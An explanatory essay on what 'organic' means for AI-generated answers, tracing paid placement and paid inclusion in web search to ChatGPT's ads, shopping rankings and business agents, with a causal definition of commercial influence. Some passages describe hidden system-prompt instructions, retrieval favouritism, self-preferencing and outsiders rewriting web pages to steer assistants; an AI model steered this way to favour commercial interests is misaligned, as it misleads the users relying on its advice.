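# Why "organic" is hard to define for a generated answer

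## Where does the word "organic" come from, and how is a generated answer made?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answer questions in running prose, and several now show advertisements next to their answers. Their operators label the ads and describe the answer itself as "organic", or as independent of advertising. In this usage, an organic answer is all or part of an answer that the operator presents as not paid for. It is harder to say exactly what that rules out. A manufacturer that paid the operator nothing may still have written many of the web pages the answer is based on, and an operator may have a commercial reason to favour one shop over another even when no ad appears.

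The word "organic" came to AI from web search, where its meaning was fairly clear. Advertisers paid for some of the links on a results page, and the search engine's ranking software chose the others, which were the organic results. The earliest example in Grammarphobia's usage column *Who's killing organic search?* (2013) is from a March 2002 trade magazine, in which an executive at a San Diego marketing agency compared "organic optimization" with paid listings. The word has remained a marketing term. In *Organic search* (2018), Jobin and Ziewitz found it throughout Google's material for advertisers and site owners but only once in the company's long public guide to how search works. They cite a Hamburg study in which only 1.3 percent of participants could tell the ads from the organic results on five screenshots.

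### From auctioned listings to separate ads

Some early search companies sold places in the results list itself. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced Google, describes one example. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students at Stanford, wrote that OpenText had reportedly sold companies the top position for particular queries, and that the resulting uproar helped end its role as a search engine.

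GoTo.com did the same thing openly. It started in Pasadena in February 1998 with about 100 advertisers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Search Engine Charges for High Rankings*. Companies bid on a keyword, and the page listed them from the highest bid down. Entrepreneur's *Pay To Play* (1998) explained that the bidders were followed by sites that GoTo's editors had picked, then by sites that paid nothing, and that the results showed the price each company was paying. Two years later, a search for "golf clubs" produced 240 results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther*. The first belonged to a shop that paid $1.48 per click and the hundredth to one that paid a cent, while the 140 or so sites that paid nothing came last. The same article reported that a search for "heart disease" put the American Heart Association 46th because it had not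 bid.

Google kept paid links separate from its search results. When it launched its self-service ad programme, AdWords, in October 2000, the ads were text links to the right of the results, and an older premium programme placed sponsored links above them, according to Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000). In February 2002, Google began ordering the AdWords links by a combination of the advertiser's bid and how often people clicked the ad, and its announcement described the search results as "unaffected by payment" (Google, 2002). The page now had two rankings, and only the ad ranking used bids. In its *Founders' IPO Letter* (2004), Google added that it did not accept payment for inclusion in the results or for more frequent updating, and compared itself to a well-run newspaper whose advertisers do not influence the articles.

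Brin and Page had earlier doubted that such a wall would hold. In their 1998 paper, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers. Their example didn't involve an ad. An engine could slightly raise the scores of "friendly" companies and lower those of their competitors. They thought this bias would be very hard to detect but could still have a significant effect on a market. Their evidence was an anecdote rather than measurements. An airline had bought an expensive ad on searches for its name, and an unnamed search engine then failed to return the airline's homepage for those searches.

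### Paid placement and paid inclusion

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate seven search companies for inserting ads into their results. The FTC staff (2002) replied the following June with a letter based on the distinction between paid placement and paid inclusion. In paid placement, a site pays for a higher rank than relevance alone would give it. In paid inclusion, a site pays to be added, or added sooner, to the index, the pool of pages from which the engine draws its results.

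The staff advised search engines to label paid placement clearly, whether the paid links appear separately or among the other results. They reasoned that because engines had historically ranked results by relevance, people could reasonably assume that a highly placed result had been judged relevant, and an undisclosed payment would make that assumption false. Eleven of the twelve sites that the seven companies ran already separated paid results from the others, though some used vague headings such as "Resources" or "Spotlight".

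The FTC staff thought searchers might well gain from the wider choice if paid inclusion brought more pages into the pool without distorting their ranking. If it did distort the ranking, the engine should disclose that prominently. If every site in the index had paid, the engine was "essentially an advertising medium" and had to make this known. The staff found that none of the named engines using paid inclusion explained it adequately, but they recommended no formal action and left open whether any company had broken the law. Their letter to search companies on the same day went beyond labels by asking the companies to make no statement that might mislead people about how a result comes about.

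Paid inclusion was already a hard case, because only someone inside the company could check whether payment affected the ranking. It also changes the list even when the ranking software ignores payment. Suppose a paid page enters the pool and the software ranks it third on relevance alone. The page that was third drops to fourth, although nobody paid for a particular position.

Yahoo and Google argued over this in public at a New York conference in March 2004 (Hicks, 2004, *Paid Inclusion Under Fire at Search Engine Shindig*). Yahoo had just begun to sell inclusion in its new index, and its head of search, Tim Cadogan, described an "iron wall" between the paid service and the relevance ranking. Craig Silverstein, Google's director of technology, replied that it was hard to be sure the algorithm would produce the same result. Neither side offered data. Yahoo charged a fee for each click as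 well as a flat fee for each page, and the paid listings appeared unmarked among the organic results, according to ClickZ's *Inclusion and Its Discontents*. Yahoo therefore earned more when paid pages ranked well, and keeping the paid service separate from the ranking software did not remove that incentive. Yahoo was the last major engine to sell inclusion in its web results, and it stopped at the end of 2009, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo Drops Paid Inclusion* (2009).

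Google's own product search had listed merchants free of charge since 2002, and in 2004 the company told investors that the absence of a fee was a reason to trust the results. In *Building a better shopping experience* (2012), Google announced that the US service would become Google Shopping, a purely commercial product that ranked listings by a combination of relevance and bid price. It said this would improve data quality because merchants who pay keep their prices and stock up to date. The journalist Danny Sullivan, in Search Engine Land's *Google Product Search To Become Google Shopping, Use Pay-To-Play Model*, called this textbook paid inclusion and quoted the FTC's definition in support. Google told Sullivan that the term covered only paid results without a distinguishing label, and that its own would carry one. The new service arguably went beyond paid inclusion, since a bid that counts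 towards rank also fits what the FTC had called paid placement. Engle (2013), who ran the FTC's advertising division, wrote to specialised search engines that they should make clear when results were based even partly on a third party's payment.

Through all of this, the division between paid and organic links stayed workable, largely because of the page's form. Each link was a separate item with one position and one possible payer, the party that wanted the click, so the search company could state beside each link whether anyone had paid the company for it. Paid inclusion strained this division because sites paid at an earlier stage, to enter the pool of pages that could be listed, and an unlabelled paid page looked exactly like its neighbours. "Organic" also never meant free of commercial effort. An industry of search engine optimisation (SEO) consultants helps sites climb the organic list.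 A shop that hires them spends money to be seen, but the search engine receives none of it.

### How an assistant produces an answer

Google illustrated its 2012 announcement with a search for telescopes. Suppose a parent now asks an assistant, "Which telescope should I buy for a ten-year-old, for under $200?" Where a search engine would return a page of links, the assistant returns a few paragraphs that recommend one or two models, give reasons and perhaps name a shop. The technology could allow a commercial interest to influence the answer at every stage of its production, though this is not a claim that any company has let that happen.

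The language model behind the assistant is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Developers first set these weights in pre-training, when they have the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. If thousands of pages call one brand a good first telescope, the model will tend to complete a sentence about first telescopes with that brand, even though the process produces no list of good telescopes. Some of those pages are the maker's own marketing, and others belong to review sites that earn a commission on each sale. Licensing deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its content, can also change which text the model is trained on.

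A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning, and often on ratings of competing answers as well. The telescope question could be one of the examples. If the developers' preferred answers always name a product to buy and never suggest borrowing a telescope from the local astronomy club, the finished model will tend to recommend buying something, quite possibly on questions about bicycles too. The examples could equally favour a brand or the operator's own shop.

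Once the model is in service, the operator places a system prompt in front of the user's question. The prompt, which is usually hidden from the user, gives instructions in ordinary language about tone, tools and what to avoid. Commercial influence is easy to add here. A single sentence telling the model to mention a partner's shop whenever someone asks about prices could alter every later shopping answer, and the operator could delete it without retraining the model.

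Prices and stock change daily, so an assistant answering a shopping question will often look things up, a step called retrieval. The system turns the question into search queries, fetches web pages and may consult product feeds, the structured files in which merchants supply the operator with prices, stock and descriptions. It then includes the passages that look relevant in the model's input. This step raises almost the same disputes as search did. A merchant could pay to have its feed accepted, which would be paid inclusion, or to have it ranked higher. The operator could consult its own shopping service first, a form of self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products and no outsider pays. The telescope's maker could also rewrite its website so that assistants retrieve it, which marketers call generative engine optimisation, or GEO, the equivalent of SEO for assistants.

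Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, write that commercial influence can work through the sources an assistant surfaces and the options it compares, among other channels, and stress that these early choices can sharply limit the final answer. In the parent's case, the assistant is unlikely to mention a telescope it didn't retrieve, unless the telescope was so prominent in the training text that the model names it anyway.

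The model then computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the system prompt, the conversation and the retrieved passages. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. After the words "The easiest telescope for a child to set up is the", one brand might have a probability of 0.4 and another 0.3. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the reasons that follow will tend to fit whichever brand the software picked. Because of the randomness, asking the same question twice can produce different recommendations.

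Advertisers could pay to change these probabilities directly. Qiu and Mei review academic proposals for auctions that run token by token, some of which blend competing advertisers' preferred word choices. As of May 2026, they knew of no publicly documented commercial system that disclosed an open auction for inserting sponsored content into the text of an answer.

The last stage is the page around the answer, where the ad system can use the conversation to choose a relevant ad and show it in a separate, labelled unit. Qiu and Mei report that in May 2026 ChatGPT could show such ads below the answer to eligible users of its Free and Go plans. Copilot also put them below, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation. Google could place them above, below or, in eligible markets, within its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. The unit below the telescope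 answer might show a $179 beginner's model from a shop that won the auction. Like a search ad, this ad has a position on the page and an advertiser who pays for it.

### Ad placement and influence on the answer

The shop's box is an ad placement, a separate, identifiable unit that appears because an advertiser paid for it. Influence on the answer is a change in what the answer says, includes or omits because of a commercial interest. Either can occur without the other. The box may sit beneath an answer that would have read the same without it, as OpenAI promises under the name "answer independence". Or the retrieval step may skip a manufacturer that declined to pay for its feed, even though the page the parent sees has no advertising.

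In 2023, FTC staff advised that generative AI output should clearly separate the organic from the paid. Operators can readily do this with placements, but influence is much harder to mark. A recommendation may reflect the training text, the system prompt and half a dozen retrieved pages at once, so it may have no single payer. And if the answer leaves out a telescope, there is no place on the page to label the omission.

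Qiu and Mei define influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the question and the conversation so far. The intervention, π, is any change to the generating process that serves an identifiable commercial interest, and ∅ means no intervention. The "do" means that somebody sets the condition deliberately, as in an experiment. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x with the intervention. The second describes the baseline, the answer the system would have given without the commercial influence under test. The definition covers payment by advertisers, self-preferencing by the platform and manipulation by outsiders who never deal with the platform. This is much wider than the search industry's notion of "paid", under which a page that consultants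 had optimized for the rankings still counted as organic.

Suppose the assistant recommends a certain telescope in 30% of its answers to the parent's question at baseline, and in 45% once the maker's feed gets preferential treatment. The influence is 15 percentage points. A parent who asks once and gets that telescope cannot tell whether the assistant would have named it anyway. The operator does not know the size of the effect until it has run the question many times under both conditions.

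## What do AI companies promise about ads and answers?

Users can't measure commercial influence from a single answer, so they rely on what the operator tells them. OpenAI has published a good deal about ChatGPT's ads and answers. It calls the answers "organic", but in 2026 its staff also used the word for a model, an unpaid way of reaching a shop's chatbot, and a product that had no ads yet.

### OpenAI's two promises

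On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was starting to test ads in ChatGPT. It promised that the ads would be "clearly labeled and separated from the organic answer". Two days before the announcement, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). OpenAI's US test began on 9 February for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive plans still had no ads, and users on the free plan could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

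The full wording appears in OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the Danish edition of the February announcement, which keeps the main text in English. OpenAI promises to label ads "sponsored" and separate them visually from the answer. It also promises to keep ads out of accounts it believes belong to minors and away from subjects such as health and politics, and to give advertisers total views and clicks but no access to chats. Under the heading "Answer independence", it promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

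Users can check much of the first promise by looking at the screen. The second is a claim about cause and effect, and it covers only the influence of ads. A licensing deal with a publisher, a merchant's product feed, or OpenAI's interest in promoting its own services could change an answer without making the claim false, because none of these is an ad. OpenAI ends the announcement with a broader assurance that answers will "remain independent and unbiased", but does not specify what they are independent of.

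OpenAI's executives have worded the promise in other ways. In May, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for its ads, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken literally, this is weaker than a promise about answers, because a system prompt or a retrieved page can change an answer without changing the model. Awan may have meant the same thing as the published promise. In November, Benji Shomair, the company's vice-president of monetisation, again spoke of answers, saying they "are separate from the ads and not influenced by the ads", according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. The article reports that OpenAI drew up five principles, including answer independence, before it tested any ads, even internally. Shomair also said that advertising partners sometimes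 ask for things the company won't do.

OpenAI reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures don't show whether the answers had changed. By August the company had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October the programme had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI had reported ad revenue running at $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

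### Where the ad sits and what it looks like

ChatGPT's ads first appeared at the bottom of answers, as Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* described in February. They were in a box with a darkened background. According to AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT's Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress*, OpenAI then dropped the heavy shading and the more blatant "Sponsored" wording, and later the box itself, so that the ad looked much like the text of an ordinary ChatGPT response. These changes aren't necessarily a trend, according to the article. Google and Microsoft's Bing have always kept changing the look of their search ads, probably because users learn to skip any design they have seen often enough. Still, removing the box made the ads less separate from the answers, and the term "visually separated" doesn't set a minimum degree of separation.

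Some newer ad formats also resemble the unpaid parts of ChatGPT. Digiday's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a visual upgrade* described a test of shopping ads that show prices and customer reviews and might appear three or four side by side. ChatGPT's unpaid product listings also show pictures, prices and summaries of reviews. In October OpenAI introduced a visual format, which its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates with grocery ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. In an interview for AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, Shomair said the company wants its ads to be "very native". Advertisers call an ad native when it matches the form of the material around it. Shomair applied the word both to how the ads feel to use and to how OpenAI ranks them. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI also says it plans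 "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers.

Other operators separate ads from answers differently. When Google places an ad inside an AI Overview, the only separation may be that the ad sits in its own labelled unit within the generated block. Copilot adds a line to its ads that explains why the ad was chosen but contains no information about the answer. Perplexity, which answers questions from web sources, paused its advertising business in autumn 2025, about four months before OpenAI's test began.

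Anthropic, which makes Claude, mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in its February 2026 Super Bowl commercials. In one, a man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack fast, and the trainer starts selling him insoles that add height. The joke is about ads influencing the answer, since the advice itself turns into a sales pitch. Shomair called the commercials funny but said they did not reflect how ChatGPT makes money. Under the system OpenAI describes, the trainer would finish giving sound advice on exercise and diet, and a labeled ad for the insoles would appear below it.

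### How OpenAI's system chooses an ad

OpenAI explained how it keeps ads and answers apart in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a post of 21 October 2026 by two of its engineering leads, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam. First, a language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* repeats an example from the post. If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator may write "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the trip and the shoes.

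If the user hasn't agreed to personalised ads, the orchestrator uses the current topic and a few other details, such as general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026). If the user has agreed, it can also use information from earlier conversations that OpenAI considers non-sensitive.

The system then searches its stock of ads, using both the written queries and embeddings of the conversation. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so texts about similar things have similar numbers. According to EconoTimes, an index finds ads whose numbers are close to the conversation's, and a language model suggests candidates in a separate step. Advertisers can supply "context hints" describing where their ad might fit, but these don't guarantee placement. Advertisers never see the queries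 that the orchestrator wrote, and OpenAI has told them not to expect reports that show users' prompts.

OpenAI then filters and scores the ads. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, based on interviews with the engineers, reports that OpenAI turns its written ad policies into machine-learning models because ChatGPT receives millions of requests a minute. One model has to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who should see no ads, from people reading about mental illness in general, who might. The scoring considers predicted clicks and purchases and whether the product would add anything useful. For example, a traveller who has mentioned driving to the destination in their own car should not see an ad for a rental. OpenAI says it trained the orchestrator to consider the user's benefit before the advertiser's.

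The surviving ads enter an auction, which Awan called "very similar" to a second-price auction. In that kind of auction the winner pays roughly what it took to beat the runner-up, so bidders have little reason to bid less than a click is worth to them. The highest bid can still lose if OpenAI judges another ad more relevant. A common way to arrange this, though OpenAI's own formula may differ, is to multiply each bid by a score for the ad's quality. Suppose two telescope shops compete for the space under the parent's answer:

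- Shop A bids $3.00 a click and its ad scores 0.4, which gives 3.00 × 0.4 = 1.2.
- Shop B bids $2.00 a click and its ad scores 0.8, which gives 2.00 × 0.8 = 1.6.

Shop B wins and pays the lowest bid that would have matched A, which is 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = $1.50. If no ad is good enough, the system shows none, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

The winning ad does not have to relate to the answer above it. Awan told AdExchanger that someone who had talked about hiking in Yosemite might see a discount on hiking shoes days later, while asking ChatGPT how to revise a work email.

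### What the separation guarantees

According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, the ad system and the system that writes the reply use separate models and code. Both read the conversation, but the choice of ad doesn't affect the answer, and a slow or broken ad service doesn't delay it. If this description is accurate, the separation blocks the most direct way for ad money to influence the answer. A model recommending a telescope would have no information about which shops bid or which one won, and a shop couldn't get a more favorable mention in that reply by bidding more.

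Some evidence from outside the company fits this account. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* analyzes ChatGPT traffic recorded on phones whose owners had consented. The ads arrived in the same data stream as the words of the answer, but as structured objects of their own type, so the ad and the answer were separate items by the time they reached the phone. One user account received six different ads in six conversations, including a Grubhub offer of Chinese food during the planning of a trip to Beijing. The recording can't show what shaped the answer before OpenAI's servers sent it.

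The separation also doesn't prevent advertising from influencing answers through decisions made outside the ad system. OpenAI's staff decide how to train the answering model, what its system prompt contains and which sources it consults. If they noticed that answers naming specific products led to more clicks on ads, they could train the model to name products more often. Ads would then have changed the answers, even though the two systems had exchanged no data. No one has reported that OpenAI does this, but it is the kind of commercial pressure that Brin and Page had in mind in 1998.

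The answer can also influence the ad, because the ad system uses the conversation, including what ChatGPT has already recommended. A parent who sees an ad for the telescope that the answer praised might suspect that the maker paid for the praise. More likely, both systems were responding to the same conversation, or the recommendation led to the ad. Whether an ad matches the answer is therefore only weak evidence of whether the advertiser influenced the answer.

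### The shopping page and "partnerships"

ChatGPT's product listings are harder to classify as ads or organic results. When a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, ChatGPT can show products with pictures and details, which OpenAI says are not ads. If the user selects a product, ChatGPT may list merchants that sell it, and OpenAI has to put them in some order.

In September 2025 that order depended partly on whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying a product inside the chat. There was a reasonable case for this, since a quick purchase is convenient, but it also rewarded merchants for adopting OpenAI's own service. Both the user's interest and the company's favored these merchants, and no one outside OpenAI could tell how much each had counted. OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, doesn't mention Instant Checkout.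 It says the ranking is based on "factors like" availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the product's maker or main seller. The word "like" leaves open whether there are other factors.

Until recently, the same page made a much stronger statement, that product results were "selected independently by ChatGPT" and "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Search Engine Roundtable compared the archived page with the live one, which now reads: "Product results are not ads; how products and merchants are selected is described below." AdExchanger dates the edit to the week before 24 November 2026 and credits AI Visibility Journal, a trade site, with reporting it. Neither Search Engine Roundtable nor AdExchanger reports any explanation from OpenAI.

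OpenAI kept the part of the sentence about ad placement and removed the part about influence. AdExchanger's "cynical take" is that the edit leaves room for marketing partnerships to affect recommendations. A deal could have made the old statement false, but the edit alone is no evidence of one. Companies also withdraw statements that were always too broad, and this one may have been. According to the help page, ChatGPT already receives product data from Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, through a catalogue that helps those shops' products appear "more accurately and completely" in relevant conversations. An arrangement like that could affect which products a user sees even if nobody paid for a position, so a lawyer might well have objected to the phrase "any OpenAI partnerships".

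Shopify also became the first e-commerce partner for ChatGPT's ads in September, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Nothing suggests that the advertising arrangement affects how ChatGPT treats the catalogue. OpenAI's old help page said it didn't, but readers of the new page have only the general promise that ads do not influence answers. They have to decide whether that promise extends to a company that is a partner for both the ads and the catalogue.

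According to the rest of the page, ChatGPT selects products using the question, any saved memories, the user's custom instructions, product data from OpenAI and outside suppliers, and what the model would have answered before searching. Merchants can apply to send OpenAI a product feed directly, which raises the question of how feeds affect what the assistant retrieves. The price first shown comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest. The model writes labels such as "Budget-friendly" itself, and OpenAI does not guarantee them. The page does not give weights for these factors, except to note that price will matter more to someone who has named a budget.

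### One agent, two routes

In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with a chatbot that speaks for the advertiser. The brand chooses the material the agent answers from, such as a product feed or a help centre, according to AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. Two months later OpenAI opened Business Hub, where companies can claim a profile in ChatGPT and supply product details. Online shops and services in the United States can also publish a "business agent" there for free. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* quotes Shomair: "Think of the business agent as the organic experience." Shomair said the sponsored version was the paid experience, but the agent behind it should be the same.

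"Organic" here describes how the user arrived. Suppose the parent reaches a telescope shop's agent through ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations, and a neighbour reaches it by clicking the shop's ad. Both talk to a chatbot that OpenAI built from the shop's instructions and product feed, and it may tell both that the $179 model is ideal for a ten-year-old. OpenAI labels the agent's chat as separate from ChatGPT's own, so neither should take it for independent advice. But if the parent's conversation is organic, the word no longer implies that the seller didn't influence the text. Search engines used the word in a similar way, since an organic link could lead to a page that was pure advertising, but the search engine didn't write that page.

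Joining Business Hub is not supposed to improve a business's place in ChatGPT's recommendations. Shomair told reporters that the core product has to "maintain objectivity" and that a business's participation "should not have an impact on how frequently it appears". Shomair also said that the information a business supplies could help ChatGPT mention it in more relevant conversations. Taken literally, both statements can be true only if the business also drops out of about as many conversations as it enters. Shomair more plausibly meant that OpenAI doesn't favor businesses for joining, though the better information they supply may still help them. The case for paid inclusion twenty years ago was similar, except that businesses paid to take part. Business Hub and its agents are free for now, but Shomair did not rule out charging for them later.

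### Dots

OpenAI's newest assistant, dots, acts without waiting for a question, and in the United States it can buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, the company's payment service. In early December 2026, OpenAI extended it to all subscribers on the Plus plan, which carries no ads. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work, described a dot that has learned a family's preferences and suggests an outing every Sunday.

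Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company was "focused on the organic experience before considering how ad placements could appear" in dots. The statement leaves open whether dots will carry ads. Here "organic" seems to mean the stage of development before a product has ads. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI does not target ads using information from a user's dot, including the notes the dot keeps and what it learns from connected apps.

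The promises OpenAI made for ChatGPT would be hard to apply to dots, its AI agents. A label works because a person sees the ad beside the answer and can discount it. If a dot compares telescopes and picks one by itself, advertisers would want to reach the dot, and the user might never see the ad. The analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects ads aimed at AI agents to emerge from 2027, and thinks that if OpenAI sells placements in dots, it should have to disclose the incentives behind any ad shown to an agent. When a dot shops, it considers price, availability and reviews against the user's budget, but OpenAI would not tell Digiday how much each factor counts. The user has to approve every purchase, but only after the dot has chosen which products to suggest.

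## How could an organic answer be defined?

The *Organic search result* entry in Google's glossary for advertisers defines the term as a "free listing" that appears "because it's relevant to someone's search terms", and says that ads carry a "Sponsored" box. This combines three tests: the site didn't pay, the link appeared because it was relevant, and the link sits outside the box. Links on a search page almost always passed all three or failed all three, but a generated answer can pass some and fail others, so anyone who calls it organic has to choose which test to apply.

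OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT mix the tests in the same way. Under the heading "Answer independence", OpenAI claims that ads do not influence answers (cause), that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user (purpose) and that ads are visually separate from the organic answer (position). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also referred to payment, writing on X that the company would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

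That gives four candidate definitions. An answer, or part of one, is organic:

- by position, if it lies outside the ad unit;
- by payment, if nobody paid for the content;
- by purpose, if the operator built the system to serve only the user's request;
- by cause, if it would have been the same without the commercial interest.

The table applies them to four invented cases. In the first three, the arrangement changes which telescope the assistant recommends, and no ad appears in any of them.

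| Case | Position | Payment | Purpose | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A maker pays the operator to retrieve its pages first | Organic | Not organic | Not organic | Not organic |
| The operator favours its own shop to increase sales | Organic | Organic | Not organic | Not organic |
| A maker rewrites its website so that assistants recommend it | Organic | Organic | Organic | Not organic |
| Merchants pay a fee on each sale, which the ranking ignores | Organic | Disputed | Organic | Organic |

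### Position and payment

The position definition is attractive because anyone can check it by looking at the screen. It suits any design that keeps the ad in one piece. For example, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing an ad-free answer first and then inserting finished ads between its sentences.

Defining organic text by position, as whatever lies outside an ad unit, fails when the answer has no separate ad unit. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) divides the academic proposals for ads in answers into two groups. In one, advertisers bid for a place in the response, which keeps at least some separation. In the other, their bids change the probabilities from which the software picks each token, so the whole response may favour the bidders. The definition would count all of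 that response as organic, because none of it lies inside an ad unit. An operator could therefore make more of its output count as organic by blending the ads in better.

The payment definition handles this case correctly, since the bidders paid, but it needs some narrowing. Much of what an assistant retrieves is content that somebody paid for, such as a manufacturer's own marketing, and in a licensing deal the operator pays the publisher. "Nobody paid" therefore has to mean something like "nobody paid the operator to have this content in the answer".

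Even then, OpenAI's Instant Checkout is hard to classify. The launch announcement, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), described product results as "organic and unsponsored, ranked purely on relevance to the user". Merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed purchase, but OpenAI said that the fee did not influence the product results and that Instant Checkout items got no preference in them. When several merchants sold the same product, however, their order depended partly on whether they offered Instant Checkout.

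Whether a fee on sales makes a result "paid" should depend on whether the fee changed the list, which is a question about cause. If every such fee counted, a shop that takes commission could never have organic results, even if its ranking software ignored the commission. But if these fees never counted, an operator could call a list organic while putting the merchants that pay it at the top. The payment definition also misses self-preferencing, because an operator that promotes its own shop receives no outside money.

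### Purpose

The purpose definition covers self-preferencing, and it may be closest to what people hope for from an assistant. It also treats operators fairly when outsiders trick them. If a telescope maker fills its website with text designed to manipulate assistants, the operator can still say it was trying to serve the user.

A definition based on purpose is hard to apply because companies usually have several purposes at once. OpenAI said its ranking of merchants was meant "to optimize the user experience", but Instant Checkout also earned it a fee. The definition also can't require an operator to have no commercial motive, because useful answers keep subscribers paying. Under a more workable version, an answer would be organic if the operator would have made the same design choice without earning anything from it. This is again a question about cause, but it concerns a decision by the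 company's staff, and nobody can rerun that decision without the money.

An answer can also favour the operator without anyone intending it. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. When the category was AI assistants, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15% of theirs. This might be deliberate promotion or a side effect of training a model to know its own name. The rest of the evidence counts against a general habit of self-promotion, since Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did. If "organic" is defined by purpose, the Claude recommendations are organic if they are an accident and not organic if Anthropic intended them, even though the user gets the same recommendation in both cases.

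### Cause

Qiu and Mei's formula for commercial influence is the most exact version of the causal definition:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

It compares how likely the assistant is to recommend or select product x with a commercial intervention π and without it (∅), for a user with preferences u in context c.

The "do" means that somebody sets the condition deliberately. This matters because brands that pay differ from brands that don't. Suppose paying brands appear in 40% of answers and the others in 10%. The brands that can afford to pay may be better known or better made, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure the influence of the payments. To measure that, the operator has to switch the payment on and off for the same brand, users and questions.

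By this definition, an answer is organic with respect to one intervention if the difference is zero for every product, including products the assistant leaves out. If a telescope falls from 20% of answers to 12% when a competitor pays, the influence on that telescope is minus 8 percentage points.

The formula covers three sources of influence that can look identical in an answer, but Qiu and Mei match each with a different remedy: disclosure for paid advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-preferencing, and better security against outsiders who manipulate prompts, web pages or product descriptions. A company that refuses all advertising is still exposed to those outsiders. Anthropic, for example, has stated that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and it could keep that promise even if marketers rewrote the web pages that Claude reads.

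Qiu and Mei have adversarial steering in mind, but their formula doesn't distinguish it from honest marketing. For example, a manufacturer that adds accurate weights and dimensions to its product page serves its own commercial interest and may change the answer. Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence can help users find relevant products, so a measured influence above zero is not by itself evidence of harm.

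### Four tiers of influence

The formula measures how likely the assistant is to recommend or select x, but an intervention can change that probability indirectly. Qiu and Mei sort interventions into four tiers by what each one acts on.

The simplest case is a product mention, where the intervention changes which product the answer names. If the answer contains code, the product may be a company's software library, which the user's program will then depend on.

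An intervention on framing changes the category or story that the answer emphasises. Qiu and Mei write the category as X and split the probability into parts:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

Σ means the sum over all categories. Suppose an assistant tells half of the parents who ask about stargazing to buy a telescope and the other half to start with binoculars. One maker's telescope appears in half of the telescope answers and in none of the binocular answers, so it appears in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of all answers. A trade association then pays the operator to emphasise telescopes, and 80% of the answers now recommend one. The maker's share rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, a gain of 15 percentage points, although the deal did not name the maker and the telescope answers themselves have not changed.

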